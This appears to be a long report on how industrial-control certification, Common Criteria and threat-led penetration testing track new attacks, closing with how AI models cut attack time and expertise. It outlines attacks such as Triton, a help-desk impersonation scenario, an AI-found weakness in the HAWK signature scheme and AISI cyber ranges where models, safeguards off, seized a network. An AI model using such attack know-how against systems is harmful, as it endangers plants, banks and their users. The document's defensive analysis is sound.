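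Certification schemes can also add requirements before the committee does. According to ISASecure's *IIoT Component Certification Launch*, work on a certificate for internet-connected components began in 2020 and finished in 2022. The scheme added its own requirements to those in parts 4-1 and 4-2, and it published the rules for laboratories, ISASecure's *ICSA-200* (2022), three years before part 1-6 appeared. The faster updates happened outside the standard, as they did with the smartcard documents under Common Criteria.

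### What the certificates cover

The IEC writes the standard but leaves certification to others. ISASecure, run by an industry consortium, certifies components, systems and development processes. The IECEE, an IEC-linked international network of certification bodies, also certifies these, as well as companies that install and maintain control systems.

For a component, an ISASecure laboratory checks that:

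- the supplier followed a secure development process for this product
- the controls required for the claimed level are present
- a scan finds no unacceptable known vulnerabilities

The scan can easily keep up with new flaws because vendors constantly update the scanning software, but the list of controls changes only when the standard or the scheme does.

Certificates for a development process usually last about three years before reassessment. A product certificate covers one version of the product, tested against one edition of the standard. If the IEC revises the standard, the certification scheme decides what happens to existing certificates, because the IEC takes no responsibility for them. For example, after part 4-2 was published, ISASecure's programme for components replaced an older one for embedded devices.

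Certificates based on the old text could stay valid for years after the coming amendments are published. If a scheme accepts the old text until August 2030, the deadline for withdrawing conflicting standards, a three-year certificate issued on the last day would be valid until August 2033, six years after the new text is due to be published.

### OT:ICEFALL

In June 2022 Forescout, a company that sells network monitoring, announced 56 vulnerabilities in industrial products from ten manufacturers. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* was named as a successor to Basecamp, a project that had looked at the same problem ten years before. CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, issued advisories on the flaws. When the project ended in June 2023, the total was 61 vulnerabilities in products from 13 manufacturers.

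Most of the flaws were basic. Some controllers sent passwords over the network unencrypted, and others had built-in passwords that owners could not change. Wetzels and colleagues examined 45 product families and found at least one trivial vulnerability in each. Only 51% of the devices required any login before accepting new firmware (their built-in software), and 78% didn't check a digital signature on it.

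The study became well known for another finding, that 74% of the products had a security certificate. The figure is correct, but it covers four certificates, and only two of them, both from ISASecure, were based on IEC 62443. The others were a French government certificate and Achilles, a General Electric communications test that resembles part 4-2 but isn't based on it. Wetzels and colleagues don't report how many products held each certificate, so the figure doesn't show how many had passed IEC 62443. Some manufacturers also advertised their products as meeting level 3 or 4 without having them certified.

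The sample is also limited, because Forescout chose products that were common among its customers. Forescout also sells network monitoring, which it recommends as part of the remedy. The basic result still seems sound, because a second person checked every finding and the researchers confirmed findings by experiment or with the manufacturer. In more than ten cases, they and the manufacturer never agreed.

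For the most part, the certificates were not based on an old threat model. Level 1, the lowest, already requires users to log in, and Project Basecamp had drawn attention to insecure designs of this kind a decade earlier. Wetzels and colleagues think the certification process should have caught many of the flaws, and they give two main reasons why it didn't.

One problem is that assessors often check only whether a control is present. Older versions of Siemens's WinCC OA, software for supervising industrial plants, checked passwords on the user's own computer by default. An assessor would see the login screen reject wrong passwords, but an attacker could bypass the screen and send commands straight to the server, which required no password. The levels make this worse because they build on one another. A login that passed at level 1, where the only threat is casual misuse, also counts towards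 level 4. Wetzels and colleagues doubt that assessors examine it again more strictly when a manufacturer applies for a higher level.

The other reason is that manufacturers can leave large parts of a product out of the evaluation, including the proprietary protocols engineers use to reprogram it. Without the source code or a specification, an assessor would have to reverse-engineer such a protocol. This took Forescout's researchers between a day and two weeks of work for a single protocol and five to six person-months for a complex system. The time ENISA suggests for evaluating a smartcard chip would have been enough to find many of these flaws.

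The usual reply to the study, that many of the flaws lay outside the certified part, is therefore partly right. But a certificate that leaves out the reprogramming of controllers is not worth much, because reprogramming a controller is among the most dangerous things an attacker can do to a plant.

In Industrial Cyber's article *OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities raise few eyebrows, though OT cybersecurity defenses must be bolstered*, Richard Robinson, head of the security company Cynalytica, argued that most of these products date from before the internet, when plants were isolated and nobody asked for passwords or encryption. Yair Attar of the security company OTORIO wanted certification to cover how a device is installed. Robinson's argument explains the designs well, but it doesn't explain why anyone certified the products later, when many plants already had outside connections.

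Certificates for development processes had a similar problem with scope. In *Concluding OT:ICEFALL*, Wetzels and Hassanien (2023) reviewed products in which earlier studies had found flaws. At least two of the manufacturers had a certificate for part 4-1, but they had developed the products before they got it. A buyer could easily assume that the certificate covered everything the company sold. Wetzels and Hassanien also report that certified companies still release incomplete patches, although part 4-1 requires them to look for the root cause and for related flaws.

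### Triton

In August 2017, attackers tried to reprogram the safety controllers, Triconex models made by Schneider Electric, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A safety controller shuts a process down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous, so disabling one can turn an ordinary fault into an explosion. The attackers had taken over an engineer's computer and worked out the private protocol for loading programs. Their software, later named Triton, made the controllers shut the plant down safely, and investigators then found the software.

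In SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall*, Daniel dos Santos of Forescout said that Triton and similar malware relied on design weaknesses instead of programming errors. This is slightly too simple for Triton, which also used a programming flaw in the controller's firmware, but it got in through a protocol that didn't check who was sending the commands.

In 2013, part 3-3 had already described an attacker with sophisticated means, extended resources, specialist skills and high motivation, which fits the people behind Triton well. Triton added evidence about what such people would attack. An operator who had set a low target for its safety controllers, on the grounds that nobody had ever attacked one, now had a reason to raise it. Triton isn't evidence that certificates under part 4-2 fail, because part 4-2 came out two years after Triton.

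The controllers had a physical key switch that should have prevented reprogramming, but the staff had left it in the programming position. Only 17% of the devices in Forescout's study had a switch with separate positions for running and programming. None of the systems checked a signature on new control programs, so even where there was a switch, an attacker could wait until staff turned it to the programming position for maintenance.

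## How do penetration-testing standards follow new attack methods?

An IEC 62443 assessor may only check that a controller asks for a password, whereas a penetration tester tries to get past it, with the owner's permission. Penetration-testing standards cover how to plan, run and report a test, but they mostly leave the choice of attacks to the tester. A good tester can therefore use a new method in the next test after reading about it, without waiting for anyone to revise a standard. The same freedom lets a poor tester follow the standard while trying only attacks that are many years old.

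Financial regulators require some banks to undergo threat-led penetration tests, which begin with research into who is attacking banks now and how. The regulators want tests to cover new attack methods more reliably.

### What the standards fix

NIST's guide to security testing, SP 800-115, is typical. Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, summarises it for the agency and describes three phases:

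1. In planning, the client and the testers agree on the scope and write "rules of engagement", which set the limits of the test.
2. In execution, the testers look for weaknesses and confirm them, for example by breaking in.
3. Afterwards, they work out the causes and recommend fixes in a report.

The client also decides whether the testers start outside the network or inside it with an ordinary user's account. If the client doesn't warn its IT staff, the test costs more and is riskier, but it gives a better idea of the organisation's everyday security.

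The guide lists types of technique, such as password cracking and social engineering (tricking people into helping). Testers differ in how skilfully they apply them, so two teams can get different results from the same system. There is usually no pass mark. Radack warns that testing doesn't give a comprehensive picture of an organisation's security, so a short report may mean the system is strong or the testers were weak.

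### How old the documents are

*Penetration Testing Methodology* (Khalil, 2025) compares the main documents. Khalil works for DeepStrike, which sells penetration tests, and updated the comparison in November 2026.

| Document | Latest version | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-115 | 2008 | Phases, types of technique, a template for rules of engagement |
| Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM) | Version 3 (2010); version 4 is appearing in stages | A way to measure security across people, buildings, wireless, telephone and data networks |
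| Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) | No substantial revision in years | Seven phases, from agreeing the scope to reporting |
| OWASP Web Security Testing Guide | Version 4.2; version 5 is in development | Detailed test cases for web applications |
| PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard | Version 4.0.1 | A duty to have card systems tested |
| ANSI X9.111 | 2026 | How a financial firm specifies a test and the least it should expect |

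NIST replaced *Guideline on Network Security Testing* (Wack, Tracy and Souppaya, 2003) with SP 800-115 after five years, but it has not replaced SP 800-115 in the eighteen years since.

The newest document in the table is *Penetration Testing within the Financial Services Industry* (2026) from ASC X9, the committee that writes American standards for the financial industry. The committee approved an earlier edition in January 2011, reaffirmed it in 2017 and issued another in 2018. It describes the scope of all three editions in almost the same words. Even the newest edition is mainly a framework for ordering and describing a test, so readers can infer little from its date about which attacks the testers will try.

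The older documents have obvious gaps. Khalil points out that SP 800-115 dates from before three things became normal:

- managed cloud services
- containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run
- public APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data

These gaps hardly matter to a good tester. Finding a company's cloud storage and checking whether strangers can read it still fits the phases that NIST described in 2008. NIST never meant *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) to be complete, and the guide describes itself as "an overview of key elements". Testers fill the gaps with newer references, and Khalil recommends combining a general guide with technical test cases for whatever the client uses.

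The gaps matter more when a client or an auditor treats the document as proof of quality. A client who copies an old scoping template may forget to include their cloud accounts, and then even a skilled tester isn't allowed to attack them. PCI DSS requires a documented method based on industry-accepted approaches, and Khalil lists SP 800-115 among those companies commonly use to comply. A tester can therefore cite a respected government guide without showing any knowledge of recent attacks.

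The OWASP guide differs in listing specific test cases. Each has a permanent number, so a client can see which ones the tester tried. This makes penetration tests easier to compare, but a tester who follows only the list will miss anything its authors haven't added.

PCI DSS limits the delay by requiring tests from inside and outside the network at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. A competent tester should therefore try a new method on card systems within about a year. But "significant change" refers to the client's systems, so a new attack method alone does not require an earlier test.

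### MITRE ATT&CK

Many testers model attackers using ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of what attackers do once they target an organisation. MITRE, the research corporation that helped write the Orange Book, started it in 2013 for its own exercises, in which one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them.

Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, explain how the catalogue works. Each entry describes a technique, meaning a way of achieving some goal. For stealing passwords from a Windows computer, the catalogue holds:

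- the attacker's goal, which MITRE calls a tactic (here, getting hold of login details)
- the technique (copying login details from the operating system)
- more specific versions, or sub-techniques (reading them from the memory of the process that handles logins)
- examples of named groups that have done this, with references
- ways to detect or prevent it

Anyone can propose an addition to MITRE's ATT&CK. On its *Contribute* page, MITRE asks for a description of the technique, evidence that real attackers have used it, and an explanation of how it differs from existing entries. MITRE's staff then decide whether to give the technique its own entry or add it to an existing one. According to Strom and colleagues, the staff consider, among other things, whether defenders would need a different way to detect or stop it.

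MITRE's *Version History* shows a new version every April and October from October 2020 to April 2026, and version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, and the new material includes some AI-enabled techniques.

MITRE no longer accepts techniques that people have only imagined, demonstrated in a laboratory or used in authorised tests. The rule was looser in 2020, when Strom and colleagues' revised paper allowed techniques from published research that no attacker was known to have used, if attackers seemed likely to adopt them. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* still mentions using such research, on the grounds that attackers often pick up new techniques quickly.

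The main reason to rely on observed attacks is to keep defenders from spending time on methods that are too difficult or not useful enough for anyone to bother with. Strom and colleagues call it unrealistic to cover even all the observed techniques. They give the example of `ipconfig`, a command that displays a computer's network settings. Attackers use it to learn about a network, but technicians also run it every day, so an alarm each time would be useless.

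The disadvantage is a delay that a faster schedule can't remove, because someone has to suffer an attack, notice it and publish the details before MITRE can add the technique. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never publicly report the vast majority of discovered incidents. JHAS, by contrast, collects smartcard attacks from laboratories, so it can act before criminals use them. An attack developed in a laboratory, like Roche's on the YubiKey, wouldn't qualify for ATT&CK until a criminal used it.

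MITRE's catalogue has followed observed attacks in its coverage of hypervisors, software that lets one computer run several virtual machines. In March 2020 MITRE dropped a technique called "Hypervisor" because of "lack of in the wild use" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2020). In April 2025 it added ESXi, a widely used hypervisor, as a platform of its own after a surge in attacks. Adam Pennington, who leads the project, said that attackers "tend to go wherever you're not looking" (MITRE). The dropped entry described a different kind of attack, so removing it wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a defender who relied only on the catalogue would have learned of the danger to ESXi after the surge had begun.

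### A threat-led test, step by step

The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have run threat-led tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required certain financial institutions to carry out such tests. Iason's *ICT Risk* (2025) explains that TIBER-EU supplies the method for the tests DORA requires.

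The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) explains the British procedure. For example, the regulators might ask a large bank to test its payment service.

Preparation takes about six weeks. The bank forms a small control group of senior people. Nobody else at the bank may know about the test, including the security staff who watch for attacks. The regulators choose the services to test, the bank lists the systems behind them, and together they agree on what the testers should try to achieve, such as sending a fraudulent payment. The bank then hires two accredited providers, one to gather intelligence and one to carry out the attack.

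The intelligence phase takes about ten weeks. The intelligence provider writes one report on what an attacker could find out about the bank, such as leaked documents or an exposed server, and another on who would probably attack it and how. Suppose the second report identifies a criminal group whose members phone help desks, pretend to be locked-out employees and ask for new passwords. The provider turns this into a scenario, often using ATT&CK's terms, and the testers draft a plan to carry it out. The regulators, the bank, the intelligence provider and the testers then review the reports and the plan in a three-hour workshop.

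The attack phase lasts about fourteen weeks. The testers phone the real help desk, get a password and try to reach the real payment system. CREST (2025), a body that accredits testing companies, warns that a badly run test could cause outages, corrupt data or expose confidential information. The control group can halt the test at any time, and the testers may stop just before doing damage. The intelligence provider stays available, so the testers can still use information that arrives after the plan is final. Before this phase ends, the testers report what worked and assess how well the bank detected and responded to them.

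During closure, which takes about four weeks, the bank completes its plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulators hold a debriefing with both providers. The regulators also supervise the repairs, which can continue long after the test ends.

These estimates add up to 34 weeks, but the Bank of England finds that a test takes 9 to 12 months on average. The time depends partly on hiring the providers and on when they are available.

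The European rules set firmer time limits. According to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide to the legislation, the attack on live systems must last at least 12 weeks. The attackers then have four weeks to deliver their report. Within ten weeks, the defenders must write their own report, and the two sides must review the attack together. This review, known as purple teaming, helps the defenders see where they could have noticed the attack.

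Institutions covered by the European duty must repeat the test at least every three years. CBEST has no fixed interval. Regulators regularly decide whom to test and can also request a test after an incident, and a bank can ask to be tested.

### What the British tests found

The regulators publish a summary of their findings every year. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests and counts 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. The scenarios most often imitated state-backed attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and usually involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or an insider.

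Most of the weaknesses testers found were ordinary, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets and employees with more access than they needed. Some help desks barely checked who was calling.

Outdated threat models don't explain these weaknesses, because any list of attacks from the past twenty years would have included weak passwords and missing patches. The intelligence probably made the tests more realistic, because testers knew which attackers to imitate. But the two graduates who tested a C2 system under the Orange Book would have recognized many of the weaknesses these testers used.

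Newer attacks might also have worked, but testers have little reason to try a difficult method when an easier one succeeds. Until banks fix the basic weaknesses, these tests will provide little evidence of how well the banks would withstand more advanced methods.

### Lists of attacks or fresh intelligence

One way to keep a standard up to date with attackers is to list their attacks and revise the list, as OWASP does for web applications and JHAS does for smartcards. The other is to require research into what attackers are doing now, as the financial regulators have done.

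| | List of attacks | Duty to gather intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| When a new method enters the tests | After the authors revise the list | In the next test, if the intelligence provider knows of it |
| How easily buyers can compare results | Fairly easily, because testers try the same things | With difficulty, because every test is different |
| How outsiders can check it | By reading the list, if it is public | Hardly at all |
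| What it depends on most | The authors | The intelligence provider and the testers |

The duty has the advantage of removing the drafting and transition stages from the update lag, but it creates a long wait between tests. Suppose a bank finishes a test under DORA in June 2027 and criminals start using a new method in July. Nobody has to try that method on the bank until the next threat-led test, which may not finish until June 2030. That three-year wait is still much shorter than the 90 months in the example of a five-year certificate. The bank may also commission ordinary penetration tests in between.

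The Bank of England also wants the intelligence to describe scenarios that are probable, not just theoretically possible, and to include evidence from real attacks. This requirement keeps testers from inventing far-fetched scenarios, but, like ATT&CK, it will rarely cover a method that researchers have published but criminals haven't yet used.

Providers also know less than a determined attacker might. The Bank of England acknowledges that real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore the law, while providers have about ten weeks and must obey it. Information about a bank's internal network is especially hard to obtain legally. To make up for this, the bank being tested gives the provider some information about its systems and past incidents.

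Qualified testers may be scarce too, although the evidence is indirect. The availability of providers affects how long a test takes, and the Bank of England worries about firms relying too heavily on one provider. It now strongly encourages firms to hire a different provider from last time, and regulators will ask firms that don't to explain why. The EUCC, by contrast, sends a reassessment to the original laboratory. The British approach seems better for catching what the previous tester missed, but it is harder to follow if there are few providers.

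Secrecy is the hardest weakness to fix. A report on how to break into a bank is dangerous, so the bank removes technical details even from the version it sends to regulators. Other banks see only the yearly summary. The 2025 summary linked its findings to ATT&CK for the first time, which makes them more useful to other defenders, but it doesn't show how often each technique worked. If criminals later break into a tested bank, outsiders can't tell whether the intelligence report left out the criminals' method or the testers tried it and failed.

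The bank also chooses and pays its testers, much as a vendor pays its Common Criteria laboratory. It has more reason than a vendor to want honest results, because a real attack would harm it. But its managers may still want a good report for the regulators. The Bank of England therefore requires providers to report any sign that a firm has manipulated a test, for example by leaving out vulnerable systems or warning its security staff.

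### How testers qualify

Because the standards leave so much to the tester, examinations are one of the few places where anyone checks what testers know. CREST accredits testing companies and certifies individuals. For CBEST, the Bank of England has added its own requirements. Providers must belong to CREST and employ people who have passed its examinations for one of three roles:

- leading a threat intelligence team
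- managing a simulated attack and its risks to live systems
- carrying out the attack

Certified staff must sign off all the main activities and reports, though some team members may not have passed an examination. A bank that suspects a provider of using underqualified people for important work has to alert the regulators.

The UK's CHECK scheme does a similar job for government systems. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves the testing companies, and a qualified team leader must direct each test.

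CREST certificates have traditionally lasted three years, after which the holder has to pass an examination again. CHECK team leaders also have to renew their qualifications. Renewal gives examiners a regular chance to ask about new methods, but a tester who passes just before they add a topic may not face questions on it for almost three years.

The lag probably matters less for people who test every week than for someone who qualified years ago and now mainly manages others. People who test every week learn new methods from colleagues, conferences and tools long before an examiner asks about them. Under CBEST, the manager may sign the report.

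## How has AI changed attackers, and how have the schemes responded?

Accreditation bodies examine testers because breaking into a well-protected system has always taken a skilled person and a lot of time. In 2026, AI models did some of this work in hours or days, with people supplying little more than a goal. AI therefore reduces the time and expertise an attack needs, which are two of the factors that Common Criteria evaluators score. It does much less to reduce the need for equipment, samples and inside knowledge, so scores should fall further for attacks on software than on chips. None of the schemes seems to have revised its points for this yet.

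### Sixty hours against HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic announced an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

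HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme. They had not settled whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently, and Claude found one. This cut the expected work of attacking the smallest keys by a factor of 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger keys are still impractical to break.

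The person running the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. Most of the human input was project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas. An evaluator scoring this attack would have to decide whether it required an expert, which is no longer obvious.

The attack extended well-known tools. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. This should worry certification schemes more than a mathematical breakthrough would, because nobody has had time to try the many published tools on every product.

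Comparing 60 hours with two years is a little unfair to the human reviewers, who had other candidates to examine and other jobs. $100,000 is a lot to spend on one attack, though a government or a successful criminal gang could afford it. No certified product was at risk, because HAWK was not in use.

### A network with nobody on guard

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In its earlier ranges, AISI planted a weak route for the models to find. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. The models started connected to the network but without login details, and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems.

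OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

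AISI's test was easier for the models than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with hacking. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to notice an intruder, and AISI had turned off one of Windows's defences for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services sooner than intended. A bank undergoing a CBEST test has people watching for attacks, so these results can't show how the models would do there.

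The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But it also cautioned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

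### How fast the tasks are growing

AISI also measures progress with shorter exercises. It estimates how long each one would take a human expert, then works out the expert time at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The table shows how quickly this figure has been doubling for the best models, and includes two estimates based on other groups' data.

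| Estimate | Type of task | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's results | Software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber attack | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

METR is a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The first three figures are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the last is from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so its task lengths are not directly comparable with AISI's, but the growth rates are similar.

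Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and these models solve nearly all of them. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each exercise. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate what length of task the models can complete.

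Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US congressional subcommittee that the new models were on trend and should not have surprised anyone. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation supported by the leading AI companies. His evidence included a forecast that the best score on a software benchmark would reach 87% by early 2026, close to the 93% that Mythos scored. But percentage scores are a poor way to detect a jump when they are already close to 100%. Going from 87% to 93% nearly halves the error rate, from 13% to 7%.

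How soon ordinary attackers get the same abilities matters more for certification than the disagreement does. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI found that the best open-weight model trailed the leaders by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in earlier tests. The NCSC expects open models to roughly match the Zero Energy results during 2027.

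### What the falling price does and doesn't show

Using AI to look for flaws is also getting cheaper. Each new generation of models has cut the cost of the same analysis roughly tenfold, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*, an article from CERT-EU, which protects the computer systems of EU institutions.

The cost fell less on Zero Energy. The median cost of taking over the network was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a drop by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI released the two models less than five months apart. These figures come from one simulated network and two models from one company, so the general rate of decline could be quite different.

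Neither prices nor benchmark scores directly measure the ability to attack. A typical benchmark question has one known answer, while an attacker must get a long series of steps to work on a system whose owners may notice and respond. Meserole told the subcommittee that many public cyber benchmarks are also becoming too easy to show further progress. A falling price shows only that models can repeat something more cheaply, not when they will manage something new or what the first success will cost.

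Evaluators have little reason to assume that research like the HAWK attack will stay expensive for the five years of a certificate. If it became ten times cheaper with each generation of models, $100,000 of work would cost $1,000 two generations later, though nobody has shown that costs fall this fast.

### Old attacks with less effort

Vendors are finding far more flaws in their software than they used to. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

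Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. This is partly good news, because attackers can't use a flaw against customers who have installed the patch.

The evidence from actual attacks changed during the autumn. In the same speech, Horne said that the risk was growing because attackers could find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Martin noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws discovered.

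Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many attackers combined software written for authorised testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, and therefore easy to detect, and exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

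A report from the EU agency ENISA in the same month similarly found that AI created opportunities for better defence as well as better attacks, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026).

CERT-EU cites Google's estimates that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and now take minus seven days, meaning that the average attack comes a week before the patch. At the lower Common Criteria levels, evaluators rely on database searches, which won't find a flaw that attackers exploit before anyone has recorded it.

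CERT-EU also gives an example of how little expertise some attackers now need. FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical skill, used AI to write much of its software and was briefly the world's most prolific user of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

If AI mostly helps attackers use familiar methods, the schemes' lists of attacks may still be fairly complete. But the points assigned to those attacks may be out of date, because they record how much effort each attack takes. A laboratory could therefore try every attack on the list and still pass a product that is now too easy to break.

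### The payment chip with AI help

The hypothetical attack on a payment chip scored 32 points, one more than AVA_VAN.5 requires. The attacker measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions and uses statistics to find its secret key. An attacker with AI help would probably need less time and expertise, but the reductions in the next table are assumptions because none of the tests described above involved a chip on a laboratory bench.

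With modest AI help, a proficient person finds the attack in three weeks, while an expert used to need seven. Repeating the attack is no easier. With strong AI help, a proficient person finds it in six days, and someone with no special skill can then repeat it in six days per chip, down from ten.

| Factor | Without AI | Modest help | Strong help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack | 5 | 3 | 2 |
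| Expertise to find it | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Time to repeat it | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Expertise to repeat it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the chip's design | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Samples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment, both phases | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 27 | 22 |
| Attackers the chip resists | High | Moderate | Enhanced-basic |
| Highest level it can pass | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.3 |

Modest help is enough to fail the chip at the level that European rules generally require for passports. Strong help costs it another level.

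AI doesn't change the last three factors, which add up to 14 points. It doesn't make a probe station cheaper or give a thief access to somebody's bank card. The attacker still has to buy the chips, open the packages without ruining too many, and hold a probe in the right place.

Physical measurement also limits how far the time can fall. If the chip performs 20 encryptions a second, recording five million of them takes almost three days, whatever software analyses them. An attack that takes between a day and a week scores 2 points for finding and 4 for repeating, so under these assumptions strong help already brings the time scores as low as they can go.

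Inside knowledge is the least certain of the three. A model can't read a design document that the manufacturer keeps secret, but it might work out the design from measurements. Human researchers did something like this when they found the ROCA flaw without seeing Infineon's source code. If AI made the secret documents unnecessary, the score with strong help would fall from 22 to 16, the lowest score that gets any rating.

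It is also unclear where the AI itself belongs in the table. If an evaluator counted $100,000 of model usage as equipment, its price would make it specialised. That wouldn't change the score in this example, because the probe station is already specialised, but it would raise the score of an attack that otherwise needs only an ordinary computer.

The unchanged factors protect software less. Suppose an expert (6 points in the general Common Criteria table) spends two months (7) finding a way into a firewall, with brief access to it (1), public information (0) and an ordinary computer (0). The total is 14, just enough for the firewall to pass AVA_VAN.3. If a model found the same attack within a day for somebody with no training, the attack would score 1. That is an extreme assumption, but Zero Energy's median run took less than a day.

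Time and expertise supply 13 of the firewall's 14 points, compared with 18 of the chip's 32.

### Many talks and no new table

People who run Common Criteria schemes are well aware of AI. Their international conference, ICCC, was held in Rome from 28 September to 1 October 2026, and 14 sessions on the programme had AI or language models in the title. A Cisco vice president gave a keynote on modernising Common Criteria "in the Age of AI", and officials from Italy's cybersecurity agency spoke about new ways to evaluate and maintain products.

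Most of the other titles are about certifying products that contain AI or using AI to help with certification. One describes a French proposal for evaluating products that contain AI. None of the 14 titles mentions attack potential or attackers who use AI, though speakers may well have discussed both.

The rules in force have changed very little. The draft of the current European smartcard table and the forewords to the May 2026 edition of Common Criteria both list changes, but none of those changes are for attackers who use AI. JHAS may have dealt with the subject in its confidential guidance, but outsiders can't tell.

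MITRE has gone further by adding some AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK. This helps testers choose what to try, but ATT&CK doesn't score how much effort an attack takes. GlobalPlatform is still planning its rating method for software attacks. The plan lists agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out long tasks by itself, as a topic under "time".

Evaluators could lower scores without a new table, because the existing factors already cover how long an attack takes and how skilled the attacker must be, and none of them requires the attacker to work without AI. Agreeing on how much AI help to assume is difficult. One laboratory might assume the attacker has a public chatbot that refuses many requests, and another might assume an open model with no safeguards. For the payment chip, that choice could easily determine whether the manufacturer gets its certificate. JHAS already harmonises the date when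 an attack method becomes mature, so it could presumably harmonise this assumption too.

The European Union's main response so far is a set of plans. European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, presented on 7 July 2026, includes:

- more capacity to evaluate AI models before companies sell them in the EU
- a "European Blueprint", developed with ENISA, for secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity
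- a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors can test AI tools
- a competition to develop AI for defence

The Commission also wants organisations to use AI to find flaws in their own systems. An action plan doesn't change certification rules, and the Commission's summary doesn't mention the EUCC or its points tables. The access blueprint could still matter to evaluation laboratories if it covers them. Companies restrict their strongest cyber models to selected users, and a laboratory without access to them may be testing products with weaker tools than some attackers have.

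Laboratories have begun to use AI in their own work. The German laboratory TÜVIT gave a talk at the conference about its successes and failures with AI. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), the abstract for the talk, raises the problem of reproducibility. Under Common Criteria, another evaluator should be able to repeat a result, but a language model may take a different route each time.

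CERT-EU built a system for its own penetration tests in which several AI agents divide the work, from reading source code to exploiting a flaw and writing a patch. The system used publicly available models and found exploitable vulnerabilities in working applications. Although CERT-EU is not a certification laboratory, laboratories that evaluate software could build something similar.

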